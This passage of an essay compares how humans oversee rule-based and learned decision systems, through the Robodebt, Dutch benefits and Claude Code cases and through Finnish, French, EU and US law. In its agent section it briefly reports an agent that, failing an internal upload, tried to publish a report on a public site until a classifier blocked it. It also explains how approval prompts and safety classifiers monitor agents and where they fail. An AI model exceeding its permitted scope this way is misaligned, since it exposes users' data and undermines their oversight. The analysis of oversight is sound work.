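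The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the scheme crude and cruel, and found it neither fair nor legal. Lawyers inside the government had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law, which required the use of people's actual income. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning of debts.

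Anyone with a calculator and a set of payslips could find the fault, and recipients, journalists and welfare lawyers had described it publicly by early 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher authority, but the department did not appeal and kept using the rule for other people.

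Boucher expects people who understand a symbolic system to spot its mistakes and change the code. People who understood Robodebt spotted its mistake fairly quickly, but they could not change the rule themselves, and the people who could were counting on the money. The Royal Commission recommended that governments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. This would help with errors that officials don't know about, but it would have helped less with Robodebt, because the officials' own lawyers had already pointed out the error.

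In Michigan, a system called MiDAS compared unemployment claims with employers' records. For almost two years from October 2013, it found people guilty of fraud without any review by staff. The state later rechecked 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong.

### The Dutch benefits model: learned scores, with an official deciding

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to decide which applications for childcare benefits its staff should check. The authority's analysts chose the inputs, which included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Training on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect determined how much each input counted. The model scored every application, and those with the highest scores went to an official.

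The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated the model in 2020, described it as self-learning, and so did Amnesty International a year later. It was certainly a learned system, but "self-learning" can also suggest that the model kept changing by itself from one applicant to the next, as the small loan model did. It is less clear that this happened, but it matters little here because officials could not see how the model reached its scores, whether or not it kept changing.

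An official decided each flagged case. According to Amnesty, she received no information about why the model had given the application a high score. Herbert, in the invented hiring case, also received advice without reasons, but he could compare it with his own ranking. The Dutch official had nothing specific to agree or disagree with. A high score might have meant that the reported childcare hours looked implausible or that the mother was Moroccan, and the official would have had to treat both files the same way. She was in the loop by Boucher's definition, but she had no way to notice that the system was sending her the wrong people.

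Reviewing more cases would not have helped her, because the problem was how the model selected them. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants make mistakes at the same rate, one in ten. The model sends her 50 of the Dutch applications and 200 of the foreign ones. If she checks them perfectly, she finds 5 mistakes by Dutch applicants and 20 by foreigners. All her decisions are correct, but her results seem to show that foreigners make four times as many mistakes. If the authority then trained a new model on those results and counted every unchecked application as correct, the model would learn that foreign applicants were riskier. These figures are invented, and the published accounts don't establish that the Dutch model went through exactly this cycle, but a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't rule it out.

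The model was only part of what went wrong. The tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents unjustly, many of them as fraudsters, and the worst of the harm came after it had selected them. For years it read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €12,000 and should have paid €1,000 of the childcare costs herself, but had proof of paying only €800 of it, might have to repay the whole €12,000 rather than just the part connected with the missing €200. People had chosen that reading, officials applied it, and the courts upheld it until 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to hundreds of families at once, without needing a model, because they suspected the families' childminding agency. A parliamentary committee described the affair in December 2020 as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

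The model influenced which parents the authority checked. That is a serious charge, since the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But the parents who were checked would still have faced ruin over small mistakes if the authority had chosen them by lottery, so the charge is different from what people usually mean when they say that an algorithm ruined these families.

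The officials who reviewed the cases were badly placed to find the fault, and so were the parents, who often could not learn what they had done wrong. Journalists, two persistent members of parliament and the data protection authority exposed it. An auditor could have objected to the use of nationality on the first day without reading the model's weights, because a person had put it on the list of inputs. She could not have learned from the list how much nationality mattered for a particular family. For that she would have needed something like the bank's postcode test.

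### AI agents: learned systems, with fewer human checks

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers, is the agent with the best public data on supervision. Anthropic trained its model mostly by the methods used for other language models. The user states a goal, and the agent works out the steps. By default, Claude Code originally required the user to approve each action before it took effect, which put her in the loop in the strictest sense. She could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt when she wanted to, which put her on the loop, provided she was watching.

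Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how users change as they gain experience. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

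Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something needs redirecting rather than approving each step. That is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to use limited attention. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is steering the work towards a better result, so it is weak evidence of how often users would catch a damaging action.

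The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. In over a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. People therefore still make real decisions, but the model selects which ones, much as an active learner selects the examples that people label. The model does not ask users about matters on which it is confident but wrong.

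Half a year later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presented evidence that having users approve each action had not worked well. Users had approved 97 per cent of the requests they saw. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

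The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with something to lose. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it suggests that each additional request for approval makes the others less useful.

In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode a second learned system, a classifier, largely replaces the person in deciding whether each action goes ahead. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and in the study it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

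Some of the evidence for this change is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged for review, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The company also has a commercial interest in the change, because its product is more useful when it runs for longer. It still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

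In one incident, an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A tired user could easily think this upload request was the same as the last one. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user then decided what to do.

Many users had already stopped deciding case by case before the company changed the default. By June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands without asking. Some of those rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Users who wrote such a rule had replaced their individual decisions with a poor rule, because it didn't separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules but keeps the narrower ones and applies them before the classifier. The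 classifier is also meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation.

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a more orderly way of choosing what people see. A separate component would handle every request for human involvement. An organisation would define when a person has to step in, who that is, whether they approve or only monitor, and how the request reaches them. An agent might pay small invoices alone but send a large one to the right manager. The proposal would make a company write down who decides what, which would have helped the departments behind the Dutch model and Robodebt. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, this may be a sign that the organisation can safely automate them. That is risky because a long record of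 approvals may show only that nobody was reading the requests. The testers approved more than 86 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Finding an agent's mistakes is easier in programming than in most other work. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the previous version, undo the change and read a log of what the agent did. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Its data come mainly from programmers, so the pattern of approving less and interrupting more may not hold in a hospital.

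### Longer tasks and fewer decisions

How many decisions people make also depends on how much work they hand over at once. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, uses a "time horizon" to measure how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

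*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

The 27 hours are a measure of difficulty. They are how long a skilled person would need, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. Nor does the figure mean that a user can safely leave the agent alone with such a task, since it fails at half of them. To see how quickly reliability falls off, suppose for illustration that the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long:

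odds of success = 27 / length of the task in hours

On tasks that take a person 27 hours, the model's odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on tasks of 27 / 4 = 6.75 hours. A 99 per cent success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which limits the tasks to about 16 minutes. The real curve has a different slope, and METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. But an accountant or a surgeon would care more about the 99 per cent horizon than about the one in the headlines.

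The average also hides differences between tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who has learned which tasks belong to which group can spend her time on the ones the model always or sometimes fails. Learning this takes experience with the particular model, and new models arrive every few months.

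The exact length is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the growth rate hardly depended on the method used to estimate the human times, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the true figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

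Real work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do less well when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These findings suggest that people will keep deciding what is worth doing for longer than they keep deciding how to do it, though they cast little doubt on the direction of change.

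A hypothetical task illustrates the effect on the number of human decisions. It would take a skilled programmer 27 hours, and an agent would need 400 actions to complete it.

| Arrangement | Points at which a person decides |
|---|---|
| She approves every action | 400 |
| She divides the work into one-hour tasks and reviews each result | 27 |
| She hands over the whole job, approves a plan, answers four questions and reviews the result | 6 |

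The figures are invented, but both sets of data suggest a shift toward the arrangements lower in the table. METR's results mean that the last arrangement has become possible for some work, and Anthropic's show users giving up the first. The horizons double about every 3.6 months, but they measure what models can do, so we can't tell from them alone what people will let models do. In early 2026 the difference between the two was still large. Half of the turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

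Human checks seem to become rarer as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent of those on the most complex. Anthropic used a model to classify the actions, and the model tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower.

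Six decisions may be no worse than 400. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. Perhaps they think harder about plans, or perhaps plans are more often wrong or more a matter of taste, but in each case their answers affect the outcome. The last decision is the hardest, because the reviewer has to judge in one sitting work that would have taken her more than three working days, and she did none of it herself. If the tests pass and she approves the work after ten minutes, she has formally decided the case, much as the Dutch officials did.

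It is therefore no longer obvious what counts as "the case". Anthropic mentions that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and that people review the finished changes in the morning. Humans are out of the loop for each action the agents take overnight but in the loop for each change, because somebody must accept it before it becomes part of the company's software. A company that promises a human in the loop has said very little unless it specifies which decisions the human makes.

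A driverless taxi has to brake without a person's approval, because nobody could give it in time. Staff at a remote centre can respond when a car stuck behind a delivery van requests guidance. People also decide in advance where the cars may drive, and later whether they may continue operating.

### What four cases can establish

These four cases are enough to show that written rules can run with nobody deciding and that learned systems can run with an official deciding every flagged case, so neither technique determines the human's role. They also give a fair idea of how such systems fail. In Robodebt, a simple rule was wrong about a whole class of people, and it harmed them all before anyone with the power to change it would do so. In the Dutch case, a person looked at every flagged file but not at the reasons for the flag. With agents, people could see what they were approving but mostly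 stopped looking. MYCIN might also have failed in one of these ways if doctors had used it.

These cases are not evidence of how often any of this happens, because they are famous for having gone badly wrong or, with MYCIN, unusually well. A rule-based program that has paid the correct pension for thirty years would not prompt a Royal Commission. Counting more scandals would not help unless we also knew how many systems of each kind were in use. Suppose governments ran 5,000 rule-based systems, ten of which caused scandals, and 500 learned systems, five of which did. The rates would be 0.2 per cent and 1 per cent, so learned systems would be five times as likely to cause a scandal despite having caused fewer in total.

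The cases also differ in more ways than a table of four cells can show. Robodebt and the Dutch model differed in technique and in who decided, but also in their legal systems, what they were looking for and how much money was at stake for the state. Both targeted people who depended on the state for money and had little means of fighting back, and that may have mattered more than anything about the software. Separating these influences would require a list of the systems in use, including the unremarkable ones, with the number of decisions each has made and the share found to be wrong when an independent person checked a random sample.

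## Laws that treat written rules and learned models differently

Legislators have had to decide on principle whether it should matter if a system follows written rules or a learned model. Finland and France let a public authority's computer decide a case alone only if people have kept control of the rules it applies. The EU's AI Act covers most learned systems and some that follow written rules. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, apply regardless of technique and depend instead on whether a person took part in the decision.

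### Finland: rules that a person wrote in advance

Finnish authorities were deciding cases by computer long before any general law allowed it. In 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the tax authority's automated procedure unlawful, because no sufficiently precise legislation supported it. Parliament responded with *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act that took effect on 1 May 2023. Under its section 53e, an authority may close a case without a person checking and approving the result if it meets two conditions:

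- Nothing in the case needs case-by-case judgement, or an official has already made that judgement.
- The decision rests on "processing rules" that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law after considering the matter in advance.

The section of the law does not mention AI. A companion law defines processing rules as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The Finnish Government's bill for both laws, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), explains that this definition excludes techniques based on probability instead of rules, such as learning AI. In *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*, a briefing by two ministry officials, Vainio and Helin (2023) attribute the exclusion to the other condition, the bar on case-by-case judgement, which they say rules out learning AI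 in practice.

The two explanations would lead to different conclusions about a learned model that exercises no real judgement, such as one that applies a single threshold. This model might be acceptable if the objection is that machines shouldn't exercise judgement, but it isn't acceptable if the objection is that a person must write the rules.

The Finnish Government calls having people write the rules a key means of human control. These rules are an expert's description, in ordinary language and perhaps with flowcharts, of how the conditions in a statute translate into steps for a computer. Programmers then write the code from that description. According to Vainio and Helin, the official who approves the description is in principle responsible for its lawfulness, and the authority must be able to show for at least five years which rules decided a particular case. The authority must also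 publish its decision to start using the system.

A Finnish authority needs an acceptable legal ground for every rule, so an official who writes a rule with an income threshold must be able to say which provision the threshold comes from. This requirement partly answers Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules specified what the program should do but not why.

The Finnish Centre for Pensions, for example, issues certificates confirming that people who work abroad are still covered by Finnish social security, and it has automated many of them since 2014. The program checks the applicant's details, the employer's business number, the period and the countries of work. It issues the certificate if everything fits and otherwise sends the application to a member of staff. Only staff may refuse an application. The Centre says it "does not use self-learning technology or artificial intelligence" for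 these decisions, and Traficom, the transport agency, makes a similar statement about its own.

Reserving refusals for people goes further than section 53e requires. A mistake in the rules can then give someone a certificate she shouldn't have, but can't deny her one without a person looking at the case. After an automated decision, the law lets the recipient ask the authority to correct it, free of charge, unless it simply granted her request. An official must normally handle the claim. As an exception, Finnish Customs can approve such claims automatically, but an official still makes every adverse decision.

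Finnish law bars learned models from automated decision-making but not from advising officials. At PRH, the patent and registration office, software drafts decisions for an officer to check and finalise, and nothing in section 53e would stop a learned model from doing the drafting. To prevent authorities from passing off automated decisions as advice, the Finnish Government says that purely formal approval isn't enough. The officer has to go through the content of the decision and satisfy herself that it is correct. It is hard to see from outside whether she does this, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that many officers won't.

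The present government wants to relax the rules. The Ministry of Justice's decision *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (Oikeusministeriö, 2025) set up a study, running until the end of 2027, of which legal provisions would be needed before AI could be used in administrative decisions. The ministry notes that authorities had not yet reported many concrete needs for AI in decision-making, so the push to relax the rules seems to come more from the government's programme than from the authorities that would use AI.

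The rules on advice to the public are changing faster. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a bill meant to take effect in January 2027, would let authorities use AI in chatbots that answer questions. The 2023 rules kept many AI methods out of these chatbots too, partly because nobody had settled how officials' legal liability would apply. That concern is close to Matthias's worry about responsibility.

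### France: control over changes to the rules

The French Constitutional Council reached a similar result in a different way. In decision 2018-765 DC, of June 2018, it reviewed a data protection law that allowed authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. It upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy prevents it from explaining those features, it can't use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. If someone appeals to the authority, it can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

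The last safeguard requires the authority to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on algorithms that can "themselves revise the rules they apply" without the authority's control and validation.

The legal test in Finland is who wrote the rules, while in France it is whether the authority knows the current rules and can explain them. An official cannot explain a refusal to an applicant if the program changed its threshold overnight and nobody noticed.

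### Whether a frozen model would pass

The difference matters for frozen models, which can't revise anything. Suppose a public lender takes over the small loan model from the earlier example, freezes it after its update, and lets it decide alone. The weight is 0.867, the bias is −0.973 and the cutoff is 0.75. Someone who earns 2.3 times her repayment gets:

- sum = 0.867 × 2.3 − 0.973 = 1.021
- score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.021)) = 0.735

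The lender refuses her, but it can show her this calculation and tell her that she would have needed a ratio of about 2.39. That explanation is as detailed and clear as most people could want. The model would probably pass the French test. If it updated itself every night, it would fail unless an official checked and approved each new version before it took effect.

A frozen network with a hundred million weights is a more doubtful case. It doesn't revise its rules, but the lender would struggle to explain in detail how it treated a particular applicant. Both models also raise the question of who defined their rules. The Council described the law as allowing algorithms to apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. The decision doesn't settle whether the lender defined the weights by adopting them, or whether training defined them and the lender merely accepted the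 result.

Freezing the model makes no difference in Finland. Nobody drew up the number 0.867, so neither model could decide alone. But an official could do the algebra and write a rule in plain Finnish that approves anyone who earns at least 2.39 times the repayment. That rule would treat every applicant exactly as the frozen model does, but a person would have drawn it up in advance.

She would still have to show that the rule follows from the law. If the statute said the lender should approve people who are able to repay, she could argue that 2.39 is a reasonable reading of "able" and use the records of past borrowers as evidence. The Finnish Government allows authorities to turn general wording into fixed thresholds for typical cases. If a rule that refused people from a certain postcode amounted to discrimination, she could not defend it this way, however well it predicted defaults.

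A Finnish authority could probably use what a model has learned, but only if the result is short enough for an official to write out and defend. The three-rule list that CORELS produced is short enough, though a rule based on age would need a good legal reason. A large network is too complex to write out this way. Requiring written rules makes a named official responsible for each one, which seems a better justification for the Finnish test than suspicion of statistics.

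### The EU AI Act and the test of inference

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. It doesn't reserve decisions for written rules, but these requirements don't apply to systems outside its definition of AI, whatever people use them for.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its autonomy can vary, and it need not adapt after deployment, so a model that stops learning once deployed can qualify. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it names both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches"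 as techniques that make inference possible. The latter draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, so the Act covers much of symbolic AI.

In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines, which don't bind the courts, to clarify what counts as AI. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. They exclude basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database, and simple predictions, such as using last year's average as this year's forecast. By this standard, the bank's rule about income isn't AI, because the program makes one comparison that somebody specified. MYCIN would be AI, because it linked rules together to work out a recommendation for each patient that nobody had written down.

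Programs that give identical advice could fall on different sides of this distinction. Suppose an expert system asks twenty yes-or-no questions about a patient. Its developers could run it on all 1,048,576 combinations of answers, store the advice in a table and replace the expert system with a program that looks up the advice. That program would give each patient the same advice as the expert system, but it wouldn't reason from one rule to the next. The Commission also counts inference that takes place while developers build a system, so the program might still be AI because of how they produced its table. If experts had filled in the same table by hand, the program presumably wouldn't be.

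Simple learned models raise the opposite problem. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among established methods that can fall outside the definition, because they don't go beyond basic data processing. The small loan model is a logistic regression. But the passage is about systems that improve mathematical optimisation, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. It would be strange if the most common kind of credit score fell outside the definition, so a bank that relied on the passage would be taking a risk.

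The table gives the likely answers for a public lender whose program decides alone. It assumes that the cases need no individual judgement and that applicants can have a person reconsider the result.

| Program | Allowed in Finland? | Allowed in France? | An AI system under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written rule about income | Yes | Yes | No |
| An expert system that links hundreds of written rules | Yes, if every rule rests on the law | Yes, if the lender can explain the result | Yes |
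| The small loan model, frozen | No | Probably | Unclear |
| The small loan model, updating itself every night | No | No | Unclear |
| A large frozen network | No | Doubtful | Yes |

Finland and the EU treat expert systems differently because their laws use different criteria, a difference that is lost when both are described as laws about "AI". In Finland it matters that people wrote the rules, while under the AI Act it matters that the program reaches conclusions nobody wrote down.

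The definition has a serious gap. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which involves no inference in the Act's sense, so the duties for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to a similar scheme.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

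- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These rules generally don't require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

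The list is sensible, but it covers only what overseers are able to do. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and were free to ignore it, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many mistakes overseers must catch. A regulator could still ask how many they do catch, because it's hard to see how else a company could show that its oversight is "effective".

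Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its definitions and prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

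### Medical software in the United States

In US law, whether a regulator needs to examine medical software depends partly on whether health professionals can understand the basis for its recommendations. Since 2016, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted some decision software from regulation as a medical device. The software must advise health professionals, not patients, and work from medical information, not from images or signals. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

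The law's exemption doesn't distinguish written rules from learned models. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to describe in plain language the program's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of testing. A learned model could meet this standard if the doctor had enough information to reach her own view. In practice, written rules have an advantage. The exemption also doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, which rules out many of the most successful learned systems, such as those that look for cancer in scans.

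MYCIN could show doctors its rules, but it still might not be exempt. The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its advice, and meningitis, one of the diseases MYCIN covered, is an emergency. It is also debatable whether a rule is the "basis" for advice if the reason for the rule is missing. Without that reason, a doctor could check that MYCIN had applied an unfamiliar rule correctly, but not whether she should follow the rule.

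In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance, which had expected exempt software to offer a list of options, not a single answer. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors from reading options nobody would choose. It also brings exempt software closer to the type that selects an action, and in the experiments on automation, that type left people worse prepared for failures.

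The exemption depends on what the software is intended to do. A developer has to enable doctors to review the basis for the advice, but doesn't have to show that doctors on a busy ward actually review it. If they don't, neither the doctor nor the FDA has checked the recommendation.

### Laws that ignore the technique

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

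The article applies to written rules as much as to learned models, so Finland needed legislation even for programs that simply applied tax law. Traficom explains that the 2023 laws supply the legal basis the GDPR requires. Sweden, by contrast, allows automated decisions in a short provision that doesn't specify a technique. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (2025) notes that growing interest in AI has led to only minor changes in Swedish administrative law.

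How a neutral law applies to a decision depends on whether a person really took part in it. The Finnish Government quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without influencing the outcome. When a person asks for human intervention, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

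The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company gave her only general information and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

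The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to make either company explain the score. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it because it hadn't refused the loan. The judgment matters for any system that gives advice, because a company can no longer avoid Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the customer.

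It is less clear how to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. Suppose officers at two banks follow the score in 97 cases out of 100. At one bank, they read every file and usually agree with the score because it is good, while at the other they accept whatever score appears on the screen. The rate of agreement doesn't distinguish the two banks, so a court could learn more from how long the officers spend on each file, what information they see, and what they do with test cases in which the score is known to be wrong.

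In February 2025 the Court added, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company could meet this requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can easily work this out for both loan programs, and also for a large network by changing one fact and running it again. The person wouldn't learn everything that influenced the decision, but what she learned would be true, whereas a simplified model of the system might be wrong about it.

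### The case for each approach

The best reason for making the law depend on the technique is that an inspector can apply such a law before anyone has been harmed. She can ask an authority for its rules, the name of the official who approved them and the legal ground for each rule, without having to watch staff at work or guess how carefully they read. If a written rule is wrong, a court can strike it down for everyone at once, whereas with a large network the court would first have to find out what the rule was.

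Another argument comes from the trade-off between flexibility and guarantees that Bolander described. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) finds the same trade-off and cites tests in which programs had to plan how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems but only 23.63 per cent of those that needed at least 20 steps, while a symbolic planner solved them all.

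That model dates from 2024, and current ones complete far longer tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The point about guarantees is stronger, because a high success rate doesn't prove that the next plan will work. But a separate program can provide the guarantee. Lean can check proofs that neural networks write, and a simple program can check whether a plan stacks the blocks correctly. A law based only on how a system produces its answers would not account for these checks.

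A guarantee of accuracy also does not make a rule fair. Robodebt made no arithmetical errors when it divided incomes by 26. When Carchidi says that symbolic systems guarantee accuracy, he can only mean that they carry out their instructions accurately, and those instructions may be unfair.

He wants the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in research that combines neural networks with symbolic methods for safety-critical uses, where a failure could injure people or damage the environment. He also proposes new ways to evaluate such systems, a study of whether civilian AI needs "Autonomy Readiness Levels" modelled on the US military's scale for new technology, and a national research institute. None of these proposals would restrict learned systems by law. They seem a reasonable use of the argument about guarantees, because they aim to build and measure reliability, whereas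 banning learned systems would mean assuming that written rules are already reliable.

The main objection to technique-based laws is that they target the wrong source of danger. Robodebt's central rule was short and written by people, so it would have passed a test based only on who wrote it. The Finnish law does better because it also requires a legal ground, an accountable official and a person to hear complaints. Robodebt's designers would have found those requirements much harder to meet than the ban on learning AI, and they could apply equally to learned systems.

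Laws that regulate by technique can also push learned models into a less visible role. If the law lets a model advise but not decide, an authority under pressure to save money can keep the model and have one employee approve its output all day. The Dutch benefits model formally only selected cases for an official to review, so a ban on automated decisions by learned models would not have covered it.

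A technology-neutral law would cover Robodebt as well as the Dutch model, and it wouldn't become obsolete when developers invent a technique that is neither a rule nor a network. It also avoids arguments about whether an expert system infers. But it creates a temptation to meet the requirement for human involvement with a person who changes nothing. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder, but Article 22 can still fail if a legislature authorises solely automated decisions and chooses weak safeguards.

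A Finnish authority has to satisfy both the GDPR and the 2023 laws, so it must write down its rules and also let a person reconsider the result. Human judgement can then protect people both when an official writes a rule and when someone objects to a decision. However, the authority can't use learned models for decisions that they might make better. This matters little for a certificate that depends on dates and countries, but it would matter more if a tested model could find people who were entitled to help and whom the written rules had missed.

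## Human control in weapons policy

The Finnish and French laws rely partly on a person reconsidering a case when somebody objects. People killed in an attack can't object afterwards, so debates about weapons concentrate on what people must decide beforehand. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems that armed forces use solely for military purposes. The main texts on weapons are a directive of the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and drafts that governments have negotiated at the United Nations.

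### The loop in public debate

Engineers talked about humans in the loop decades before campaigners did. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 1965 report for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The terms reached a wider public in November 2012 through *Losing Humanity*, in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any country deployed them. Human Rights Watch classified weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop when they select targets and use force. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only when a person commands it.

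Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was on the loop but supervised it too little to make a real difference. None of the definitions depends on whether people wrote the weapon's rules or a model learned them from data.

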